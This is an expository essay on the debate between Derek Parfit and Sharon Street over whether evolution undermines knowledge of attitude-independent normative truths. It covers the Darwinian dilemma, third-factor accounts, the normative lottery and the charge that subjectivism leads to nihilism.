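# Derek Parfit's reply to Sharon Street on evolution and objective value

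## What did Street argue, and what view was Parfit defending?

Derek Parfit (1942–2017), a British moral philosopher at All Souls College, Oxford, and Sharon Street, a philosopher at New York University, disagreed about whether some things matter regardless of what anyone cares about, and whether creatures produced by natural selection could know that they do. One case illustrates most of the disagreement. In it, you will be in agony next week unless you take a small precaution today, but you don't want to avoid the agony, and you still wouldn't even if you thought it through calmly and knew all the facts. Parfit thought it obvious that you have a reason to take the precaution, because of what agony is like. On Street's view, whether you have a reason depends on what else you value. If none of your values, followed through consistently, counted against the agony, you would have no such reason,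 though she can add that natural selection left very few people like that.

The reasons at issue are normative reasons, which are facts that count in favour of doing, wanting or believing something. Parfit (2001) doubted that anyone could explain the idea much further, since "counts in favour of" only means "is a reason for". Such reasons need not motivate anyone. For example, the fact that the ice on a lake is thin is a reason for a skater to stay off it, even if the skater doesn't know that it is thin.

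An attitude-independent truth is a truth about reasons or value that holds regardless of what anyone values, wants or judges. In *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, Street (2006) uses "realism" for the view that some such truths exist and "antirealism" for its denial. Antirealists in her sense can still say that people get their own reasons wrong, but they deny that any truth about reasons is independent of all our attitudes taken together, including those we would have after reflection.

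### The Darwinian dilemma

Street starts from the claim that natural selection has had an enormous influence on what human beings value. People nearly everywhere think that they should care for their children, and that they owe their children more than they owe strangers. Thinking the reverse is logically possible, but creatures who did so would have left few descendants.

On Street's account, evolution influenced our evaluative judgments indirectly. We plausibly inherit basic evaluative tendencies, such as the pull a bird feels towards feeding its chicks or a chimpanzee's sense that a threat to its young demands a response, rather than full judgments such as that one ought to help one's offspring. Language and reflection came later, and reflection can lead us to disown a tendency. Her argument needs only the claim that if these tendencies had been very different, our considered judgments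 would have been different too, in roughly matching ways. Had we evolved more like lions, whose males kill cubs that are not their own and whose females soon afterwards accept the killer as a mate, we would presumably think differently about infanticide. Street admits that the biology is speculative and says that she trusts its outline more than its details.

A realist has to explain how this history relates to the independent truths. One possible answer is that selection led us to certain judgments, such as that parents should care for their children, because they are true. On this tracking account, an ability to grasp truths about reasons helped our ancestors to survive, much as good eyesight did. Parfit had suggested something similar in a letter that Street quotes, in which he wondered whether our responsiveness to reasons might be to us what speed is to the cheetah.

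The tracking account is a claim about why a belief became widespread, so it competes with other explanations, including one that Street calls the adaptive link account. On this account, ancestors who judged that they should care for their children tended to do so, and therefore left more children. The judgment linked a situation to a useful response, much as a reflex links a hot surface to a withdrawn hand, and whether it was true had no bearing on why it spread.

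Street thinks the adaptive link account is much the better explanation. It doesn't need independent truths, and its mechanism is much clearer. An animal that fails to notice a predator may be eaten, but it is hard to see how an irreducible truth about parental duty could harm someone who failed to notice it. The account also explains more of the evidence. Humans have a deep tendency to treat outsiders worse than members of their own group, but many people now think that being an outsider is no reason for worse treatment. If they are right, the tendency can hardly exist because our ancestors recognized a truth, but it might exist because it was useful to them.

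Selim Berker (2013), in *Applications in Metaethics*, a handout for his Harvard seminar, questions parts of the adaptive link account. It assumes that judging you have a reason to do something also motivates you to do it, strongly enough to affect how many children you raise. But some normative judgments, such as that an act is permitted but not required, don't seem to motivate by themselves. It is also unclear why we evolved normative judgments at all, when motivation alone would have produced the same behaviour. Street had left that question open in a note, guessing that judgment is more flexible than reflex. These objections are fair, but they don't make the tracking account defensible again. Berker himself expects many normative judgments to have a good evolutionary explanation, though a messier one.

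If the realist instead denies any relation between natural selection and independent truths about value, then selection pushed our ancestors towards caring for their children for reasons unrelated to whether parents ought to care. If the judgment that they ought to is true, that is luck. Street compares this to hoping a boat will get to Bermuda while leaving its course to wind and tide. The boat might arrive. But there are so many possible values, she argues, that it would be too large a coincidence to believe if ours matched the independent truth across the board.

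Street grants that reflection has changed our values a great deal. But she argues that it could not have corrected them if most were mistaken to begin with, because we can test a value only against other values, which would be mistaken as well. Parfit's main answer, that we can recognise some normative truths by thinking about them, has to refute this step of her argument.

Another possible gap is in Street's claim that a realist who asserts a relation must accept the tracking account, since any other influence would be a distortion or a matter of chance. Berker replies that she conflates the claim that selection moved our judgments towards the truth with the claim that it did so because true judgments aided survival. A realist could accept the first and reject the second. Third-factor accounts try to do this by finding one fact, such as that an act helps one's child, which both made the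 judgment useful and makes it true.

Street separately discusses pain, which might seem to be the safest case for realism. She asks whether a sensation has to bother you to be a pain. If it doesn't, a patient on a miracle drug could enjoy the pain of his broken leg, and it would be odd to insist that the sensation still gave him a reason to stop it. If it does, the badness of pain depends on the sufferer's attitude of minding it.

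This is less damaging to Parfit than it appears. He could agree that a sensation you didn't mind at the time would not be agony. He claims that your wishes today don't settle whether you have a reason today to prevent agony next week, and the point about what pain is doesn't affect that claim. But the claim is still open to Street's original dilemma, because natural selection would have made us care about our future pain whether or not we had any independent reason to.

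Street's argument does not by itself establish antirealism. As Berker points out, its conclusion is that either there are no attitude-independent normative truths or we should be sceptical about our ability to know them. Street finds it far-fetched that we are wrong about nearly everything we value, so she gives up realism. Someone who was surer of Parfit's claim about agony than of any premise in the argument could reject the argument instead, but would then have to explain where it fails.

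### Street's alternative

The 2006 paper only sketches an antirealist view, as an example. Street came to defend a version called Humean constructivism, on which what a person has reason to do is whatever follows from that person's own values, with no values built in for everyone. As Berker roughly puts it, someone has conclusive reason to do something if she judges that she does and doing it conflicts with nothing that she more deeply judges she has reason to do. On this view, a mother who thinks she must stay at home with a sick child is right if her deeper commitments don't conflict with doing so. A man who thinks that foreigners deserve worse treatment is wrong if that judgment would not survive comparison with his other values. Parfit would class the view as a form of Subjectivism, his name for theories on which our reasons for acting all depend on our desires or aims, either as they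 are or as they would be after informed reflection.

Street's view is meant to escape the dilemma by making truths about our reasons depend on our values. Natural selection, culture and much else gave us the values we start with. We came to value our children because ancestors who valued theirs had more surviving children, and on this view it is true that we should care for them because that value stands up to scrutiny from our other values. Street therefore has no coincidence between our values and the truth to explain, and can leave the question of what caused our values entirely to scientists.

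An obvious drawback of Street's view is that a perfectly consistent Caligula, who wanted above all to torture people and had no values that conflicted with this, would have conclusive reason to do so. Street accepts this implication and argued in her 2009 paper "In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference" that it is less shocking than it sounds. The title refers to a character of Parfit's who cares about all his pains except those that will fall on a future Tuesday.

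Berker raises a different objection. Humean constructivism may explain why my judgments about my own reasons are mostly right, but I also make many judgments about other people's reasons, and whether those are true depends on their values. He thinks the best reply is that I can find out what other people value and work out their reasons from that. But this requires knowing that constructivism is true, and it is not obvious how I could know this without relying on the normative intuitions that Street says are suspect. Street answers that an alien with values quite unlike ours could reach antirealism by the same arguments. Berker doubts this because those arguments draw on intuitions about pain, motivation and disagreement that the alien might not share.

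If he is right, Street needs to defend her position against a form of her own challenge, though it doesn't follow that Parfit's view is correct. Berker (2014), in *Does Evolutionary Psychology Show That Normativity Is Mind-Dependent?*, goes further and argues that, for the most part, we can learn nothing from evolution about what ultimately grounds normative truths.

### Parfit's irreducibly normative truths

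Parfit held the kind of realism that Street was mainly arguing against. He thought the claim that you have a reason to prevent your agony is irreducibly normative, meaning that no description of what people want or of how the natural world works is equivalent to it. In *On What Matters*, Parfit (2011) wrote, "Normativity is either an illusion, or involves irreducibly normative facts." He argued that if it were an illusion, nothing would matter.

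Parfit modelled truths about reasons on those of logic and mathematics. *Varieties of Objectivity* (Kantymir 2016) discusses a passage in which he remarks that novelists invent their characters, whereas mathematicians discover their proofs. The fact that 7 is prime has no effects and does not depend on anyone's opinion, and many people accept it without supposing that the number 7 exists somewhere. Parfit thought claims about reasons can likewise be true in the strongest sense, although no object or property, in the natural world or any other part of reality, makes them true.

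Parfit named this view Non-Metaphysical Cognitivism in volume two and Non-Realist Cognitivism in volume three. A cognitivist thinks that normative claims express beliefs, which can be true or false. "Non-Realist" means only that the view posits no special entities, and Parfit is still a realist in Street's sense.

Critics have complained, fairly it seems, that it is unclear what this "non-ontological" status amounts to. Mintz-Woo (2017), in *On Parfit's Ontology*, reconstructs one argument for it as a process of elimination. We can truly say that there are reasons and numbers, but they don't exist in space and time as rocks do, so they must exist in some other sense that adds nothing to what reality contains. This overlooks the Platonist view that numbers are fully real and exist outside space and time, and someone could say the same of reasons. Parfit replied that this view is hard to understand.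 Mintz-Woo answers that this does not make it false, and that many people have just as much difficulty with merely possible objects, which Parfit accepted. Sympathetic readers have since developed Parfit's view in two different ways, one on which some necessary truths need nothing to make them true, and another on which they concern things that do not exist.

That complaint is separate from Street's, and Parfit could answer it completely without answering hers. Even if "parents should care for their children" can be true without any peculiar entity to make it true, on his view it is still true whatever parents value. Selection still had a large part in their believing it, so the match between belief and truth still needs an explanation. In a note to her paper, Street grants that many of her opponents deny positing any mysterious extra properties, but she includes them in her target anyway.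 If anything, Parfit's view makes the tracking account harder to believe, because his truths cause nothing and so can't have affected who survived. The comparison with mathematics helps him more as a point about knowledge, because we seem to know that 7 is prime although the number has never acted on us.

### The order of the exchange

Street's first paper appeared in 2006 and thanks Parfit, among others, for comments. Philosophie.ch's bibliography *Sharon Street* lists further papers in which she developed the challenge and her constructivism, including "Constructivism about Reasons" (2008) and "Mind-Independence without the Mystery" (2011). Drafts on both sides circulated well before publication. A 750-page version of Parfit's book dates from December 2008, and Berker's 2013 handout quotes a paper by Street that had not yet been published.

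The first two volumes of *On What Matters* came out in 2011. According to Mark Schroeder's review of both volumes, Part Six, which ends volume two, is in effect a separate book of some 360 pages on the nature of normative claims, which Parfit first planned as early chapters and then as an appendix. It has thirteen chapters. In the eighth, "Metaphysics", Parfit sets out his claims about existence. He replies to evolutionary doubts in the next two, "Epistemology" and "Rationalism". In the chapter after those, "Agreement", he claims that in ideal conditions nearly all of us would come to hold similar normative beliefs.

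Street's reply, "Nothing 'Really' Matters, but That's Not What Matters", is in Peter Singer's edited collection *Does Anything Really Matter?* (2016), which most citations date to 2017. Parfit died in January 2017, and his third volume, published that year, answers the essays in the collection. By then he believed he had resolved his main disagreements with two other critics, Peter Railton and Allan Gibbard. He reached no such agreement with Street, and the volume again argues against her constructivism.

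## Can we reason our way to normative truths if evolution shaped our minds?

Parfit's answer to Street starts from what he calls the Naturalist Argument for Normative Skepticism. If truths about reasons cause nothing, as he believes, they can't have caused anyone to believe them. Something in the natural world, such as evolution, upbringing or culture, caused these beliefs instead, and would have done so whether or not they were true. The sceptic concludes that we have no good grounds for thinking they are true. In *Knowing What Matters*, an essay for Singer's collection, Richard Yetter Chappell (2012) treats Street's challenge as one version of this argument. Parfit replies in volume two of *On What Matters*.

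1. We can know truths that have no effects, as we do in mathematics.
2. Natural selection gave human beings a general ability to respond to reasons. Ancestors who believed what the evidence supported tended to live longer and have more children.
3. People with this ability can use it on questions that never mattered to survival. Knowing that there are infinitely many primes helped nobody to escape a predator, but people worked that out too.
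4. Some normative beliefs have intrinsic credibility, which means that their content makes them worth accepting without support from other beliefs. One example is the belief that we have a reason to avoid future agony.
5. Nobody could show that evolution led us to true normative beliefs without assuming that some such beliefs are true. This is no objection to those beliefs.
6. It would be a strong objection if evolution had produced most of our normative beliefs, but it didn't.

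The comparison with mathematics shows that knowledge doesn't always need causal contact. A pocket calculator gives correct sums although no number acts on it. But people who knew arithmetic designed the calculator to be accurate, and Street asks what could have made our beliefs about value accurate. For our beliefs about arithmetic, natural selection is a plausible answer. Someone who saw three wolves enter a thicket and two leave, and decided that the thicket was empty, might not have lived to raise children. It is hard to think of a similar penalty for being wrong about what ultimately matters.

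A general ability to reason may not be enough either. Reasoning takes us from premises to conclusions, so we could reason well from values that are all wrong. Parfit needs intrinsic credibility to explain how we could start from the right ones. But as Chappell notes, Parfit doesn't think that a belief's intrinsic credibility causes us to hold it. We respond to that credibility by having minds disposed to believe the right things, and Street can ask how we came to have such minds.

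Street had raised a similar question in 2006, in response to the suggestion that our grasp of independent truths is a by-product of some ability that evolved for other purposes. According to Berker, she asks how the forces that shaped that ability relate to those truths, and so constructs a second dilemma. Berker thinks she again overlooks ways selection could have led us towards the truth without favouring true beliefs as such.

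### Which beliefs did evolution produce?

Parfit illustrates the fifth step by imagining a whimsical despot who orders us to show that a clock is right without assuming anything about what time it is. We couldn't do this, but our failure wouldn't be evidence that the clock is wrong. Parfit thinks Street makes the same impossible demand when she asks realists to show that evolution led us to true normative beliefs without assuming which ones are true.

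The clock example is effective against anyone who treats the lack of a neutral proof as proof of error, but less so against someone who has a specific reason to distrust the clock. If we learned that a child had spun the hands at random, we would stop trusting it, and Street thinks evolution set our values in much the same way.

Parfit concedes that if evolutionary forces had mostly produced our normative beliefs, this would count strongly against the view that we can respond to their intrinsic credibility. So he argues that evolution did not mostly produce them. He points out that natural selection only had to make us want to avoid agony. An animal that flees from pain gains little by also believing that it has a reason to flee. And the belief that a stranger's suffering matters as much as our own would have tended to lower our ancestors' reproductive success, since acting on it would have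 used time and food that could have gone to their children.

Parfit's argument about agony seems weak, because Street claims only that selection gave us basic evaluative tendencies, not full judgments. A creature with a deep aversion to pain and the concept of a reason would very probably come to believe it had a reason to avoid pain, even if that belief never helped anyone survive.

Impartial concern is a better example for Parfit. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer use it to address a problem the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick left unsolved. It seemed rational to Sidgwick both to pursue one's own good and to promote everyone's good impartially, and he found no ground for ranking one above the other. De Lazari-Radek and Singer argue that evolution explains our attachment to self-interest and to our own families but can't explain a belief in universal benevolence. They think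 we grasp the impartial principle through a general faculty of reason, which evolved because it was useful in other ways.

Kahane, in *Evolution and Impartiality*, calls these empirical claims controversial. He also reports that de Lazari-Radek and Singer concede that other fully impartial moral views may survive just as well as universal benevolence. Andrew Sepielli, who reviewed *Does Anything Really Matter?*, makes the more basic objection that unless they say more about what this faculty is and how it reaches moral truths, they have done little to explain how natural selection could have given us reliable access to those truths. Sepielli seems right. Selection probably didn't directly favour a belief that brought no reproductive advantage, but that isn't evidence that whatever did produce the belief was any better at finding truths about value.

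Their defence also fits awkwardly with Parfit's favourite example. The belief that I have a reason to spare myself agony next week is about self-interest, the kind of belief they think evolution explains away. If they answer that my agony matters because anyone's does, they make this belief depend on the impartial principle, but Parfit thought the belief was obvious without that support.

### Does it matter what caused a belief?

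Chappell thinks Parfit should not have made the concession, because if evolution didn't cause our normative beliefs, some other natural process did, and normative truths had no part in that process either. Parfit himself wrote that when certain normative beliefs helped a community to survive and flourish, this does not as such cast doubt on them. Chappell sees no reason to treat beliefs that helped individuals to survive differently.

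Chappell also challenges Parfit to explain why evolution would be a worse source of normative beliefs than other causes. Without any normative assumptions, we would have no basis for predicting that natural selection would lead us astray. If we start from our own assumptions, we can see that it didn't, because if evolution produced our beliefs, it produced beliefs in kindness and cooperation, which are correct by those assumptions. Chappell concludes that realists should deny that a belief's causes ever discredit it by themselves.

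Parfit said the trouble with an evolutionary origin for our normative beliefs is that we would have had the same beliefs "whether or not they were true". But in volume three of *On What Matters*, he replied to Street that we can't assume every possible cause of these beliefs would have been unrelated to their truth, because we don't yet know enough about the causes other than evolution.

Parfit adds an example in which you believe that incest between siblings is wrong, then discover that a hypnotist gave you this belief after tossing a coin. Had the coin landed the other way, you would now believe that such incest is not wrong. Parfit says that after this discovery you couldn't justifiably assume that your belief was true.

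Chappell's rejoinder to the first point is hard to answer. In Parfit's test, we imagine that a normative belief is false and see whether we would still have held it. But on Parfit's own account, normative truths have no effects, so changing them would change nothing in the natural world, including what anyone believes. Every normative belief therefore fails, whatever caused it, and Parfit would have done better to drop the test. He also needs a cause of our normative beliefs that is related to normative truths, even though those truths cause nothing, and he doesn't say what such a cause would be like.

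Chappell agrees that once you heard about the hypnotist, you couldn't simply assume that the belief was true, but he says you couldn't have simply assumed it before either. In both cases, he thinks you should examine the belief in the light of everything else you think. Whether you find a good reason against incest won't depend on how you came by the belief. He has also imagined a freak bolt of lightning that creates an exact copy of the mathematician Leonhard Euler. Although the copy exists by pure chance, he could still prove theorems and know that they were true.

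This goes too far. The fact that incest seemed wrong to you was some evidence that it was, but it stopped being evidence once you learned about the hypnotist. Philosophers call such a discovery an undercutting defeater. Mogensen (2014), in *Evolutionary debunking arguments in ethics*, explains that an undercutting defeater gives us a reason to distrust the grounds for a belief, but not necessarily a reason to think the belief false, as when we learn that someone has doctored the evidence.

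If you discover that a hypnotist gave you one of your moral beliefs, you can rely on your others to reassess it. You couldn't do this if the hypnotist had given you all of them, and Street's argument concerns nearly all of our values at once. Chappell could reply that the copy of Euler also got his whole mind by accident. But we can check the copy's proofs using mathematics we already trust, whereas Street questions our trust in our own values.

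Mogensen also thinks that most debunking arguments focus on the wrong evidence. He argues that learning that natural selection did not favour moral beliefs for being true does little to undermine them, and that we should worry instead about evidence that our moral outlook reflects accidents of descent. Whales, for example, have horizontal tails because they descend from land mammals that ran by flexing their spines up and down. A horizontal tail has no advantage over the vertical tail of a fish. If some of our values have a similar origin, they are closer to the result of the hypnotist's coin toss than to anything that helped our ancestors.

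### Is Parfit's defence circular?

If Parfit is right about the clock, a realist may assume some normative truths when explaining how evolution led us to them, as third-factor accounts do. Berker explains their structure with an example. Suppose you intend to stay at home sick tomorrow, and you tell me so. Your intention causes both my belief that you will stay at home and your staying there, so my belief isn't a lucky guess, even though it doesn't keep you at home and tomorrow's events can't have caused it today.

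A third-factor account connects the judgment that parents should look after their children to its truth through a third factor, the fact that care protects a child. This fact helped to cause the judgment and also makes it true. The second link isn't causal, so the truth of the judgment doesn't have to cause anything. Robert Nozick suggested an account like this in 1981, and David Enoch, Erik Wielenberg and several others have since developed their own versions.

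Street has two objections. The first is that the account relies on a further judgment, that the protection of a child gives parents a reason to act. Evolution shaped that judgment too, so her dilemma also applies to it. The second is that such accounts are trivially question-begging. They assume the values that evolution gave us and then observe that evolution led us to the right ones, which restates the coincidence without explaining it. Sepielli's review of *Does Anything Really Matter?* reports that Street makes a similar complaint against Parfit in her 2017 reply, where she finds it unacceptable to use the content of a judgment to defend the process that produced it.

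Parfit would say that by this standard we couldn't trust our eyes either, since we learned what we know about eyes partly by looking. Street responds by comparing two ways of defending perception. In the first, I look around the room and note that there are six chairs, a laptop and a table. I add that evolution gave me the ability to make this judgment, and conclude that the ability is reliable.

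The second defence starts from the fact that we can bump into medium-sized objects, eat them or be eaten by them. Creatures that could detect them accurately therefore tended to have more descendants, including us. Street grants that this defence is ultimately circular, since we rely on perception to learn about predators and descent. But she thinks it still gives us some reason to trust perception, whereas the remarks about chairs give us none. She puts third-factor accounts in the same class as those remarks.

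*Applications in Metaethics* disputes both parts of this. In it, Berker says that third-factor accounts resemble the better defence of perception, because they too combine particular claims into a general explanation of why a faculty is reliable. He also doubts that the better defence is any good. If we found a book of unknown origin about a forgotten period of history, and it described how careful officials destroyed every inaccurate book of its kind, that would give us no reason to trust it.

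Chappell states the disagreement more clearly by distinguishing two ways to explain why a faculty is reliable. A constitutive explanation appeals to the general nature of the faculty's subject matter. Physical objects by nature have effects, for example, which helps explain how creatures could come to detect them. A substantive explanation assumes particular truths about the subject, such as that pain is bad, and shows how we would come to believe them. Street accepts only constitutive explanations, and on Parfit's view there can't be one for normative truths. Chappell thinks realists should reject Street's requirement and use everything they believe, including their beliefs about value.

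Sepielli says that if we couldn't explain how our eyes detect tables, we would find that mysterious and trust them less, and he asks why ethics should be different. Chappell's best answer is a comparison with induction. Someone who took every past sunrise as evidence that the sun won't rise tomorrow could be consistent, and we have no neutral argument against him, but we still expect the sun to rise. The comparison helps Parfit, although people disagree much more about values than about whether the sun will rise.

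Katzke, in *Debunking Debunking's Debunkers*, sets out a related criticism by Katia Vavova and defends Street against it. Vavova considers two principles that Street might be using. The first is that we must give up a belief if we have no independent reason to think it true. We have no such reason to trust perception as a whole, so this principle leads to scepticism about everything. Katzke compares this point to Parfit's clock. The second principle is that we must give up a belief if we have good reason to think it mistaken. Street then needs evidence of error, but her evidence is that what helps us to reproduce often differs from what is good, which is itself a judgment about value.

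Katzke replies that Street need not assert this judgment, because realists already accept it and she only has to show that their own beliefs conflict. This is a fair point about method, but it doesn't prove much. Most realists believe that evolution led us to false beliefs about some things, such as how to treat outsiders, but that doesn't mean they should expect the same about nearly everything.

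### The normative lottery

Street also compares the realist to someone who insists she has won the New York Lottery when her only reason for thinking so is that she entered. There are countless consistent systems of value, and various causes might have led us to any of them. A realist who says we happen to hold the correct one is claiming to have beaten enormous odds.

Chappell quotes this passage from Street's manuscript "Objectivity and Truth: You'd Better Rethink It", which Katzke lists as published in *Oxford Studies in Metaethics* in 2016. It is a different work from her 2017 reply to Parfit. Street grants in the manuscript that realists may give an answer that is ultimately question-begging, but she objects that their answer only repeats that we won.

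A simple illustration with invented numbers shows what the comparison depends on. Suppose that there are 1,000 possible value systems, that exactly one is correct, and that we hold system 1. If each is equally likely to be correct, the chance that ours is correct is 1 in 1,000. Now we learn the evolutionary history, H, that led us to system 1. By Bayes' rule, the chance that system 1 is correct given that history is

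P(1 | H) = P(H | 1) × P(1) ÷ [P(H | 1) × P(1) + … + P(H | 1,000) × P(1,000)].

If normative truths have no effects, the history was equally likely whichever system is correct. All the P(H | …) terms are then the same and cancel out, so P(1 | H) = P(1). The chance that system 1 is correct stays at 1 in 1,000. But if we had started out 60% confident in system 1, with the other 999 systems sharing the remaining 40%, our confidence would stay at 60%.

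Things would be different if the truth had influenced our evolutionary history, as on the tracking account that Street rejects. For example, evolution might have been ten times as likely to lead us to system 1 if that system was correct as if any other was. Someone who began by thinking each of the 1,000 systems equally likely to be correct should then raise the probability of system 1 from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 101.

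Learning about evolution doesn't by itself make it improbable that our values are correct. Street's conclusion follows only if the odds were low to begin with, and Chappell denies that they were. We give every lottery ticket the same odds because we know that the winner is picked by chance. No such process determined which values are correct, and Chappell thinks it far more likely from the start that pain is bad than that it is good. Equal odds are also less neutral than they seem, because they depend on what we count. If 500 of the 1,000 systems treat pain as bad, giving each system equal odds still makes the chance that pain is bad 1 in 2.

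But the calculation doesn't help Parfit unless he can justify his starting odds. If he is confident because the badness of agony seems obvious to him, the same calculation shows that this obviousness is no evidence, since evolution would have made it seem obvious whichever system was correct. His confidence has to come from the content of the claim, not from how strongly it strikes him. Parfit calls this kind of support intrinsic credibility, and Street sees no reason to think that we can detect it.

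Chappell tries to make this less worrying by distinguishing two kinds of luck. Someone who gets the right answer by luck from a bad method doesn't know the answer, but someone who was lucky to acquire a good method and uses it properly can know it, just as someone who narrowly escaped being raised in a cult can know things that cult members don't. Chappell thinks realists need only the luck of having acquired a sound mind. This seems right as an account of how moral knowledge is possible, but it doesn't show whether we have any, since a man who thought pain was good could also say he was lucky to have a sound mind.

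### Does Street's view pass her own test?

Berker points out that Street's constructivism has trouble with other people's reasons, and he extends the objection to a person's judgments about their own past or future reasons.

Street could reply that evolution gave other people much the same values as mine, so my judgments about their reasons will usually be right. Berker thinks this assumes more agreement than there is. The reply also gives me no reason to trust my judgments about beings with a different evolutionary history, including the imaginary characters in Street's own arguments.

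The better reply is that I can work out their reasons from their values, but this relies on constructivism itself. Berker argues that Street's two objections to realists who appeal to a third factor apply equally to her constructivism. Both sides can give the same causal explanation, and each adds one claim about what makes normative judgments true. If the realist's claim begs the question or faces a higher-level dilemma, he says, so does hers.

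Street answers that anyone's values lead to constructivism, so she needn't rely on her own. In one reply, Berker uses Street's example of Beth, who judges that she has conclusive reason to eat a bowl of chili and also that she has conclusive reason to live a long and healthy life. Beth doesn't know that the chili contains peanuts, to which she is fatally allergic. Street says that Beth should follow whichever judgment is more deeply hers, which depends on how strongly she holds it and how central it is to her other values. But people could disagree about how to weigh strength against centrality without being confused about what a reason is. Berker concludes that Street is making a substantive judgment about reasons, which evolution could have influenced like any other.

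Berker thinks Parfit's side can answer the original dilemma case by case. The realist can attribute to evolution those beliefs that look wrong on reflection, which Berker suggests might include the belief that incest is inherently wrong. For beliefs that look right, such as the belief that one's own pain is to be avoided, the realist can give a third-factor account. Some other judgments may be by-products of a general ability to reason. The charge of circularity would remain, but Berker regards it as the old problem of defending any basic faculty without using it. He thinks this problem may have no solution and that Street's view faces it too.

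## Would nothing matter if Street were right?

Parfit thought that if Street were right that there are no attitude-independent truths about value, nothing would matter. Street thinks that many things would still matter.

*Normativity* (Parfit, 2006) begins with a young Swiss guest of the Oxford philosopher Richard Hare. The guest had read a book by Camus and concluded in despair that nothing matters. Hare suggested that he ask what the word "matters" is for. Hare's answer was that we use it to express concern, and since the guest was concerned about many things, he had no need to despair. Parfit thought this missed the point, because the guest could know that he cared about things and still wonder whether he had any reason to.

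Parfit, in *Responses*, his replies to the essays in a 2017 collection on his work, distinguishes two senses of the word. Things matter in the psychological sense if we care about them, and in the normative sense if we have reasons to care about them. Nihilists are not making the plainly false claim that nobody cares about anything. They mean that nobody has any reason to. Parfit's argument uses the normative sense:

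1. Something matters only if we have reasons to care about it.
2. If we have such reasons, it is an irreducibly normative truth that we have them.
3. If naturalism, non-cognitivism or Subjectivism is correct, there are no irreducibly normative truths about what we have reasons to care about.
4. So if any of these views is correct, nothing matters.

Naturalists, as Parfit uses the term here, believe that all normative facts are natural facts, which we could in principle discover by observation. Non-cognitivists believe that normative claims mainly express attitudes or commands. Neither group accepts any irreducibly normative truths. Some subjectivists do, since they think it is irreducibly true that we have reasons to do what would fulfil our desires. But Parfit argues that, on their view, nothing gives us a reason to have those desires in the first place. I may have a reason to take a medicine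 because I want to be healthy, and I may want to be healthy because I want to see my children grow up, but eventually we reach something I want for no reason.

Parfit does not aim this argument at Street in particular. In *On What Matters*, he calls naturalism and non-cognitivism "close to Nihilism" in a sentence that doesn't mention her, and his case against Subjectivism concerns a whole family of theories. When he answers Street by name in volume two, he discusses evolution and knowledge. The charge of nihilism applies to her only because he would count her constructivism as a form of Subjectivism.

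Parfit also narrowed his charge that naturalism is close to nihilism. According to a review of *On What Matters, Volume III*, he admitted that he had treated rival views about the nature of normativity less generously than rival moral theories. David Copp, a naturalist, called it astonishing that anyone should think naturalism close to nihilism. Parfit answered that he had meant only naturalists who deny that there are any irreducibly normative facts. Copp allows that "this act is wrong" and "this act undermines the general welfare" could describe the same state of affairs and still state different facts, in a finer-grained sense of "fact". This satisfied Parfit. He could not have resolved his disagreement with Street in the same way, because her main objection is to truths that hold regardless of what we value.

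### What we ought to believe

Parfit has a further argument for believing in irreducibly normative truths. If there are such truths, he says, one of them is that we ought to believe in them. If there are none, there is nothing we ought to believe. So someone who believes in such truths might be believing what they ought to believe, but someone who denies them could not be.

This is not evidence that there are any such truths. At most it shows that believing in them carries no risk of violating a norm about belief. Even that is doubtful, because there could be truths about pain or promises without its being true that we ought to believe them, for instance if our evidence for them were poor.

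The argument also doesn't work against Street. She accepts that there are truths about what people ought to believe and denies only that these truths are independent of everyone's attitudes. To refute her, Parfit would need the premise that if no normative truths are attitude-independent, there is nothing we ought to believe, and she disputes that premise.

### Agony

Parfit uses the person who, even after reflection, doesn't want to avoid next week's agony as a counterexample to Subjectivism. Subjectivists have to say that he has no reason to avoid the agony, unless avoiding it would serve some other desire of his.

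Hardly anyone is like this strange person, and Parfit says the case is not his main objection. If we remember being burnt or whipped, nearly all of us want never to feel that again, and Parfit asks why what we remember doesn't give us a reason to want this. He thinks subjectivists have no good answer. He then generalises: "if even agony doesn't matter, nothing matters." If the nature of agony can't give us a reason to care about avoiding it, nothing else is likely to give us a reason to care either.

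Julia Markovits, who defends a version of Subjectivism, responds by suggesting that our desires can justify one another by fitting together, as coherentists about knowledge think our beliefs can. Parfit replies that beliefs conflict when they can't all be true, whereas desires conflict only when we can't fulfil them all. Someone who wants to save one person's life and another person's sight, and can't do both, is not being irrational. He also finds it much more plausible that we have a reason to want to avoid agony because we would intensely dislike it than because wanting to avoid it would make our desires more coherent.

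The reply is less effective against Street, because she starts from judgments about reasons rather than bare desires. Someone who judges that everyone has a reason to avoid agony, but that he has no reason to avoid his own agony next week, contradicts himself, so Street can say that one of his judgments is wrong. But if he never accepted the general judgment, or anything else that conflicts with his indifference, she has to say he is making no mistake.

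David Sobel, another defender of subjectivism, tried to defend the ordinary verdict about agony in his 2011 paper "Parfit's Case against Subjectivism". Anyone in agony wants it to stop, so the person who is indifferent today will have a desire-based reason next week to be free of it. Sobel suggests that if we will later have a reason to get something, we have a reason now to help bring it about. That principle implies that the person should take the precaution today, for a reason that still comes from one of his desires.

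Parfit had said that subjectivists can't make this move, because on the theories he was discussing only our present desires, actual or idealised, give us reasons. In his view, those who think that we must also take account of our future desires hold an objective theory about reasons, though perhaps one on which our well-being consists partly in getting what we want. This dispute is partly about who counts as a subjectivist, but Sobel's reply does face a problem. His principle applies to people who don't care at all about their future selves, and it is hard to see which of their present attitudes could make it apply to them. Street can't simply adopt the principle either, because on her view it would hold for a particular person only if it followed from that person's own values.

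### Street's answer

In her 2017 reply to Parfit, Street objects that he conflates two claims. The first is that there are normative truths and we have some idea of what they are. The second is that this holds for attitude-independent normative truths. She accepts the first and rejects the second. Parfit's second premise therefore needs more argument to count against her, since people could have reasons to care about things even if those reasons depend on their attitudes.

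Street also defends internalism about reasons, roughly the view that someone has a reason to do something only if it connects in the right way with what they already care about. Parfit had argued that Bernard Williams, internalism's best-known defender, was making a claim about what "a reason" means. In his introduction to the collection *Reading Parfit* (2017), Simon Kirchin explains why this would be a problem. If "we have most reason to do this" just means "this would best fulfil our informed desires", then the theory that we have most reason to do what would best fulfil our informed desires is a tautology.

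According to Andrew Sepielli's review of *Does Anything Really Matter?*, Street responds that we should treat internalism as a substantive thesis about what our reasons are. Internalists can then use "reason" in Parfit's sense and disagree with him about which facts are reasons. Sepielli thinks she is right. Her response answers the complaint about tautology, but she must then defend what her thesis implies about agony.

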